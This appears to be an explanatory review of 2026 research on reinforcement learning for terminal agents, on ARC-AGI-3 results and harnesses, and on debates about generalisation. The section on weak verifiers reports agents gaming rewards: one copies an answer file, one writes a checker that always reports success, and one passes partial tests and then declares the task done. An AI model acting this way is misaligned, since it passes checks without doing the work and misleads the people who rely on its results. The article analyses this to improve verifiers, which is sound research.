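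Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning, security and data science. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test within a time limit. Terminal-Bench-Lite has 100 tasks, gives partial credit and is easier for small models. Yao and colleagues also used two sets of 200 tasks each, for a total of 589 tasks across the four sets.

Their training tasks came from TMax, a collection that Ivison, Yin and colleagues generated with Gemini 3 Pro (*TMAX*, 2026). A program randomly combines a subject, some skills, a type of user, a difficulty level and a kind of test, and Gemini turns the combination into a complete task. The team made 14,600 tasks this way and did not check in advance that a model could solve them, because its RL method skips any task on which every attempt fails.

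RL on TMax raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 16.1% to 28.8%. The model also improved at software repair, with its SWE-bench Verified score rising from 44.0% to 53.5%. On Terminal-Bench-Lite, it gained 15 points in the harness used for training and 9 to 11 points in three others.

### Skills before and after RL

Yao and colleagues define a skill as the ability to carry out one step correctly, such as installing a package. A habit, which they call a behaviour, is a pattern in how the agent chooses its steps. An attempt can fail because of bad habits even if every command in it is correct.

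To find out what RL changes, they had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt the 589 tasks before and after RL, and GPT-5.4 labeled which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that were rare before RL mostly stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together still tended to do so (correlation 0.83). But tasks that had drawn on similar sets of skills often no longer did (correlation 0.27). The team concludes that RL largely keeps the existing skills and changes which ones the agent uses for each task.

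Chance probably explains part of this contrast. The comparison of two skills uses 589 tasks, but the comparison of two tasks uses only 60 skills, so random differences between attempts lower the correlation between tasks more. Comparing two sets of attempts by an unchanged model would show how large this effect is.

### Habits that predict success

The team's main evidence comes from predicting which attempts succeed. It trained one simple classifier on 12 habits, which a program extracts from the commands and their output, and another on the skills that appear in the attempt and the type of task. The measure of success is the area under the curve, or AUC:

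$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a randomly chosen successful attempt, $x^-$ is a randomly chosen failed one, and $f$ is the classifier's score. An AUC of 0.74 means that the classifier scores the successful attempt higher in 74 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The habits had an AUC of 0.64 on the model's attempts after SFT and 0.74 after RL. The skills had an AUC of about 0.55 at both stages. The next table gives the AUC of some individual habits after RL.

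| Habit | AUC | Goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting something shortly before finishing | 0.632 | Success |
| Repeating similar commands | 0.631 | Failure |
| Using a variety of commands | 0.615 | Success |
| Changing approach after an error | 0.531 | Success |
| Starting with an inspection | 0.524 | Success |

Two habits central to the hypothesis, starting with an inspection and changing a failing approach, predict almost nothing on their own.

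The low figure for skills is also weaker evidence than it appears. The paper defines a skill as carrying out a step correctly, but the labels record only that the agent used the skill. An agent that writes a poor search command can get the same label as one that writes a good one.

These are correlations, and the habits may be results of success or failure rather than causes. A stuck agent repeats itself because nothing works, and an agent that has produced the right file has something to inspect. Part of the link also follows from the scoring rules. An agent can inspect its work "before finishing" only if it declares the task done, and an attempt that reaches the turn or time limit without that declaration fails automatically.

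### Rewarding one habit and penalising another

To show that a habit causes success, researchers would have to change that habit, keep the rest of the training the same and find that the agent solves more tasks. Yao and colleagues did this for the two habits with the highest AUC. They added a term to the GRPO advantage of each token,

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + s_{i,t}$$

where $A_{i,t}$ is the usual advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$. In one run, $s_{i,t}$ was a bonus for inspecting the work before finishing. In the other, it was a penalty of 0.05 per token for turns that repeat an earlier one, with a cap for each rollout. A turn counts as a repeat if both its command and its output overlap by more than 80% with those of an earlier turn.

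Both runs changed the habit they targeted, but only the penalty for repetition noticeably improved performance on the four benchmarks. The team concludes that inspecting the work is correlated with success but does not directly cause it. The bonus may instead have taught the agent to look at a file without using what it saw. Either way, the Surge AI agent's increased testing may not explain its better results.

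The experiment is evidence that one habit plays a causal role, but it doesn't show that habits account for most of what RL adds. To show that, researchers would have to keep the habits from changing during RL and find that most of the improvement disappears.

### Training on two kinds of task

If habits carry over, an agent trained on a few kinds of task should improve on others. Yao and colleagues sorted their tasks into eight kinds and ran RL on about 800 tasks from only two of them, debugging and systems. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved.

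| Kind of task | After SFT | RL on two kinds | RL on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (trained) | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems (trained) | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Numerical work | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All | 32.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

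The agent trained on two kinds of task gained an average of 17 points on the six others and 14 points on the two it had practised. Overall, it improved 78% as much as an agent trained on all eight. Some categories are small. The percentages for text fit a set of nine tasks, so the gain there is a single task.

In the text worlds of Xi and colleagues, where the commands changed from one environment to the next, only about 8% of the gain carried over. Here the shell, the harness and the source of the tasks all stayed the same, so the result is closer to generalisation within one environment. The hypothesis predicts this result, since the agent already knew the commands.

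Training on narrow material can also work surprisingly well. Ivison and colleagues ran RL on the tasks from *Endless Terminals* (2026), which mostly involve handling files and are so easy that Gemini 3 Flash solved 92% of a sample on the first try. The 9-billion-parameter model still reached 25.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 28.8% it reached with TMax. In T1, debugging made up only 1.3% of the training tasks, yet the trained model solved every debugging task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, though that category can't be large because the whole test has only 89 tasks.

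But RL doesn't always carry over to new tasks better than imitation. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips and tested them on answering questions using Wikipedia. SFT on trip planning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on the questions from 18.1% to 41.9%. RL then roughly tripled the success rate on trips, but the average on the questions ended up between 36.7% and 42.9%, depending on the reward. Learning to plan within a budget and a schedule may be of little use for looking up facts.

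### Can RL make up for missing skills?

The hypothesis also predicts that RL can't easily fill gaps in a model's skills. Yao and colleagues compared RL on the original Qwen3-8B with RL after SFT on three sets of recordings, one of which had almost no examples of running code or installing software. The model without SFT did worst. They conclude that weak models need SFT on many skills before RL.

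Having too few successful attempts to learn from would have the same effect, and the original model averaged only 5.7% on the four benchmarks. A more precise test would be to leave one skill out of the SFT data and check whether RL fails on exactly the tasks that require it.

Stronger models may not need the SFT stage. Ivison and colleagues found that SFT on their recordings raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench-Lite from 7.3% to 11.5% but lowered the newer Qwen3.5-9B's score from 41.9% to 35.5%. They think the recordings had little to add because the newer model was already heavily trained.

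### How a weak verifier rewards shortcuts

If RL mainly shapes habits, the verifier determines which habits the agent acquires, and many verifiers in synthetic tasks are faulty. In one TMax task, the agent had to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. Its own reconstruction had a similarity of 0.368 to the true text, below the 0.85 the verifier required. But the true text was in a file the agent could open, so it copied the text and earned the full reward.

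In another task, the agent had to imitate a program that compares version numbers. The original was broken and reported success for every comparison. The agent worked this out and passed by writing a replacement that always reports success. Verifiers also reject correct work. One rejected a working program because the test searched its source code for `is_alphabetic`, but the program used `is_ascii_alphabetic`.

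Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at the ticker task, the agent copies the answer file in two and tries but fails to read the video in the other six. GRPO then makes the agent more likely to look for answer files and less likely to work on the video. If good habits carry over to new tasks, the habit of looking for answer files presumably does too.

Partial credit can create another shortcut. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues trained an agent on unfiltered tasks from *TermiGen* (2026). Half the reward depended on the share of tests passed, and half on passing all of them. When training started from the model with narrow SFT, the reward rose but scores on the outside benchmarks fell. The agent had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task done. When training started from a model with broad SFT coverage, the outside scores improved, perhaps because the agent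 could actually complete more of the tasks.

Partial credit, by contrast, helped the T1 team. Yang and colleagues report that their first RL runs, with a pass-or-fail reward, never beat the SFT model. When they rewarded the number of tests passed, RL raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%, or 13 more tasks. They had first screened their tasks for weak verifiers, and at the first review a language model accepted only 5,902 of 15,000 tasks. Partial credit gives RL more information about each attempt, but it is probably safe only if the tests are hard to pass without doing the task.

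### RIVER: fewer tasks with better verifiers

RIVER is the training recipe that Yao and colleagues built on their hypothesis:

1. GPT-5.4 reads each TMax task's instruction, tests and set-up files and looks for faults. It found at least one in more than 60% of the tasks, most often a verifier that a wrong solution could pass.
2. GPT-5.4 attempts each remaining task twice, and the team drops the tasks it fails both times. About 3,500 are left.
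3. The model trains on these tasks with RL. The penalty for repetition is optional.

The filter probably misses many faults. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean. Ivison and colleagues later used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to check the whole collection, and it judged only 7.7% of the tasks free of faults. They then used the model to repair the tasks, mostly by tightening the verifiers, and kept over 13,000.

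Yao and colleagues trained four models on the 3,500 tasks and compared them with the models Ivison and colleagues had trained on the full set. They report that RL gains with the 3,500 tasks were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the scores before RL and after RL on the full set.

| Model | Lite, before | Lite, full set | 2.1, before | 2.1, full set |
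|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.7 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.8 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.9 | 57.2 | 16.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.8 | 68.6 | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Average | 37.6 | 45.1 | 18.2 | 24.5 |

The full set added 7.5 points on Lite and 6.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the percentages compare average gains, RIVER added about 15.5 and 8.2 points, for average scores of about 53 and 26. RIVER would then lead the full set by 8 points on Lite but only 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is fewer than two tasks. The 106% figure is so large partly because the full set lowered the largest model's score on Lite, which reduced the average gain that RIVER's is compared with. The two teams also ran their tests on different computer systems, and Ivison and colleagues found that this alone can change scores.

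In a comparison that held the number of tasks fixed, Qwen3-8B averaged 12.5% across the four benchmarks after SFT, 17.7% after RL on 3,500 random TMax tasks, and 19.4% with RIVER. About three quarters of the improvement came without any filtering. Better verifiers appear to help, but the model also learns a good deal from RL with faulty ones.

Together, the two teams' results give a further hint that verifiers matter. GPT-5.4 judged 35.8% of TMax tasks clean, 10.1% of TermiGen's and 3.3% of those in a third collection, TerminalTraj. When Ivison and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on each collection, its gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 followed the same order, at 12.7, 9.0 and 1.9 points. Three collections are too few to settle the matter, especially since they also differ in size and subject.

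### New abilities or more reliable ones

The hypothesis is relevant to a wider dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL, mainly on math and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models solved more problems at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made good answers more likely without adding any that the original model could not produce.

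Suppose a model solves each of two tasks 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 50% on one task and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 5% to 25%. The average chance of at least one success in 64 attempts falls from $1-0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$ to about 50%, because the trained model never solves the second task.

In a reply, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that RL does teach new skills by combining old ones. They first taught a model to apply single functions to strings of text. RL then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including in combinations it had not practised. Yao and colleagues extend this idea to agents, with commands in place of functions. On this view, both sides can be right, since RL adds few new single steps but teaches new ways to combine them.

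The distinction is also less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 60 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.2% of its attempts and has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 97%, the agent finishes 16% of its attempts and almost certainly succeeds at least once in 64. It can now do a task it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

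The terminal studies don't settle the dispute. Ivison and colleagues describe their gains as new capabilities, while Yao and colleagues, using the same training tasks, describe theirs as better use of old skills. Both rely on average single-attempt scores, which fit either description. It would be more informative to give the models several dozen attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, both before and after RL.

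It is also unclear whether the habits have to come from RL. *Endless Terminals* cites earlier work on reasoning models which found that checking, backtracking and setting subgoals help a model improve through RL, so a model may need some of these habits before RL starts. The TermiGen team tried to teach recovery by imitation. It introduced errors while recording rollouts so that the recordings would show an agent making mistakes and correcting them. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these recordings solved 31.3% of Terminal-Bench. Measuring how much the corrections contributed would require training the same model on the same tasks with error-free recordings.

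## Frontier models on unfamiliar games and real research work

Companies disclose little about the tasks they train their largest models on, so outsiders have to judge how broad that training is from results on tasks the developers have not seen. The best-known test of this kind in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The top score rose from under 1% in March to 100% in November, but the highest scores depend on the harness.

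### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet set up with Mike Knoop. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine several rules.

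The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from elsewhere would help little. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished the first time they played. Some people can therefore solve each game, but the typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

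The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. For cost reasons, the foundation stops an agent after five times the human number of actions.

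At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. The models had barely got past the start, since an agent that finished only the first level of every game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.3% ($0.2^2 \times 1/15$).

### One harness, two games

These models played without tools, using a short prompt that said they were in a game and should win it. The foundation also paid researchers to build harnesses, giving them only three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. Symbolica AI had one model direct several others, which played the game and returned short summaries. Both harnesses solved all three games.

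The foundation then tested the harnesses on public games that their builders had not seen. In a variant of one game, the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score was 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that the gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its own example is more mixed, because the Duke team had worked with neither game and the harness still helped on one of them, though nobody could have relied on it to do so.

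Later harnesses worked in nearly all the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July) presented Schema, a harness that has the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything the model has observed, and plan moves by simulating them in the program. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99%, with no change to their weights. The harness ran Opus first, then used Fable for a second attempt at any game with a score below 80.

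Scores on public games mean little by themselves, because agent designers can study those games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The annual ARC Prize competition is a better test, since its final ranking uses 55 games that almost nobody outside the foundation can access. Tufa Labs won a preview round in 2025 with 12.58%, using a small image network that learned through RL which actions would change the screen. By mid-2026 the team had switched to an open language model that plays by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the new agent won the 2026 competition with 72.56%.

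Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), ran an open Qwen model in OpenAI's Codex harness. Its agents test guesses about a game with short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. No weights were trained on the test games, though one of the selected submissions switched to RL-trained weights after six hours. So harnesses made for these games can also work on hidden ones, at least when the games share a format.

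### Two settings that tripled a score

In the spring, the foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which still scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation traced the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the standard harness also lowered scores. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

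OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept from turn to turn, and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. When OpenAI turned on both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In Schema, the model scored 95.4% on the same games with the same weights.

The foundation now reports two kinds of result, one from a standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither includes advice about the games. According to the website Noqta, Chollet rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer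 can use.

The table gives scores in percent. The foundation bases the official leaderboard on 55 "semi-private" games, which it shows only to the models it tests.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
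| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gave Fable 5.2's score as 79% in November, slightly less than the 81.2% in Faisal's report of the December results.

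### What a gap of 30 points means

GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points lower with the standard harness than with the adapter. The foundation noticed that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so most of the missing points probably come from levels the model never finished. Slightly less efficient play could in principle also explain the drop. Because the score squares efficiency, an agent that finished every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%.

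ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the September model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter but makes a large difference in the standard harness, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to redo it. The adapter still adds 61.5 points with no reasoning (bottom row), when there should be little to retain, so the way it handles a long history may matter as much as the retained reasoning.

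A heavily trained model thus still depends on its harness, but differently from the prompted agents of 2022 and 2023. ReAct and Voyager had to supply a pattern of work that the model lacked. The adapter supplies no strategy and only preserves the model's training conditions, as happens when one company trains the model and builds its harness. The best adapter run also cost less than the best standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

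GPT-6 Astra also did on its own some of what designers had built into Schema. In the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next moves. When the foundation put it in a harness that could run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

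The gap also makes the ranking of models uncertain. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness, but Fable has no adapter score, so it is unclear which model would do better under the conditions each was trained for. Gemini 4 Argon's gap of almost 48 points shows how much such a comparison can shift.

### Could the models have practised?

Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it can still practise on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new tasks in the same format, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful attempts, possibly millions of times. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Its strongest evidence is that Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the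 prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

To make such practice less useful, the designers gave the hidden games rules that overlap little with those of the public ones. Companies must also agree not to store the semi-private games, which the foundation sends them over the internet. Its testing policy acknowledges that some may leak over time. As a check, ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores. The difference is hard to interpret because the March paper describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

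None of this rules out training on games of the same general kind. The foundation's analysis of GPT-6 Astra doesn't address the question, and Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, found the result impressive but thought the key unknown was how robust it is.

Part of the rise may also have little to do with learning new rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test in which models discover the rules of text games, rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, cleared every level of all five. The copies are not exact, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the paper did not reproduce the human advantage in the number of steps. Still, the result suggests that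 this model could already infer rules in March and had trouble mainly with reading the grid. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the main obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play one game almost perfectly with the Duke harness, but the two conclusions can both be true of different games.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Most work lacks the fixed rules and definite end of a game. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) measures how well OpenAI's agents do on tasks from the company's own researchers. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

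Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they stumble on core software engineering. This is surprising if training is what makes an agent good at a task, because companies have more training tasks and better automatic checks for software than for anything else. The gap probably exists because writing serving code is harder. Monitoring a run means noticing when a known quantity goes wrong, whereas serving code has to be correct and fast on particular hardware, inside a large existing system.

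The rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that the agents became more useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from transfer. Between March and October, OpenAI released new models and the tools around them changed. OpenAI can also train on the same kinds of work that its researchers give the agents. To measure transfer, it would have to keep some kinds of research work out of training, hold the harness fixed, and compare the model before and after training.

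The average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they gave the agents only the two kinds of work above, and 39% of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be 46%. If researchers then learned what the agents are good at and raised that share to 60%, the average would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The average could also understate improvement if researchers hand over harder work as their trust grows.

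An outside evaluation is broadly consistent with OpenAI's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluation group METR. Their title also says that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Sutskever: training aimed at the tests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models can score highly and still generalise poorly. He was puzzled that models did very well on difficult evaluations yet made elementary mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

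Sutskever offered two explanations. The first is that RL may make models too single-minded. The second is that the people who choose the training environments take inspiration from the evaluations, because they want the next model to look good on release. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

In the interview, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models resemble the first, only more so. On this view, adding environments gives models more practice of the same kind, but the underlying problem is that they need far more experience than people do to learn something properly.

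### Mechanize: thousands of environments

Mechanize, a start-up that builds RL environments, published *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* in 2025. The company agrees with Sutskever that skills from RL on narrow tasks carry over poorly, but expects more varied training to fix this. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Mechanize expects RL to produce models that adapt to new tasks as easily once training covers thousands of varied environments.

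The essay also estimates how many more RL tasks developers would need. DeepSeek's R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person under six years at five minutes each. Mechanize estimates that developers would need tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work, well over a thousand times as much, to use as much computation for RL as they do for pretraining. It proposes making these tasks from existing software. An agent would receive a specification and a working program, and would pass if it built a copy that behaves the same way. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it would profit if developers took this advice.

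### The 2026 results against both views

ARC-AGI-3 tests nearly the same ability that Mechanize predicted. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of hidden games as it played them. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. If models learned new things as slowly as Sutskever suggested, they should have needed many more actions than people.

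But extensive practice on similar problems could also explain the result, since the 10,000-hour student also solves an unfamiliar contest problem quickly. The format had been public since the preview in July 2025, and the benchmark was prominent enough to attract the targeted training that Sutskever described. Outsiders don't know how many environments Astra trained in or how many of them were grid games, so they can't conclude that the breadth of its training produced the result.

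GPT-5.6 Sol's results under the two settings weaken one argument for Sutskever's view, that a model strong in mathematics fails at simple new games, which its 7.8% score in July appeared to support. On the public games, much of that failure disappeared when the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning. It then scored 38.3%, not far below the estimated 48% for the average tester.

Success on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months. These tasks are less open to tuning for a public leaderboard, so the gain is some evidence of general improvement. The spread from 25% to 79% fits Sutskever's account of uneven ability, though human specialists might show a similar spread on these tasks.

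Experiments such as *Agent-World*, *EnvFactory* and the Apple study found that variety helps, but they used far fewer environments or far smaller models than testing the Mechanize prediction would require.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of working out rules. It may be a cleaner test, because models released before then can't have trained on its format. If those models do well on it right away, under the harness conditions they trained with, that would be much stronger evidence for breadth than any score on ARC-AGI-3. If only later models do well, targeted practice would be the more likely explanation, unless those models had also improved on other new tests.
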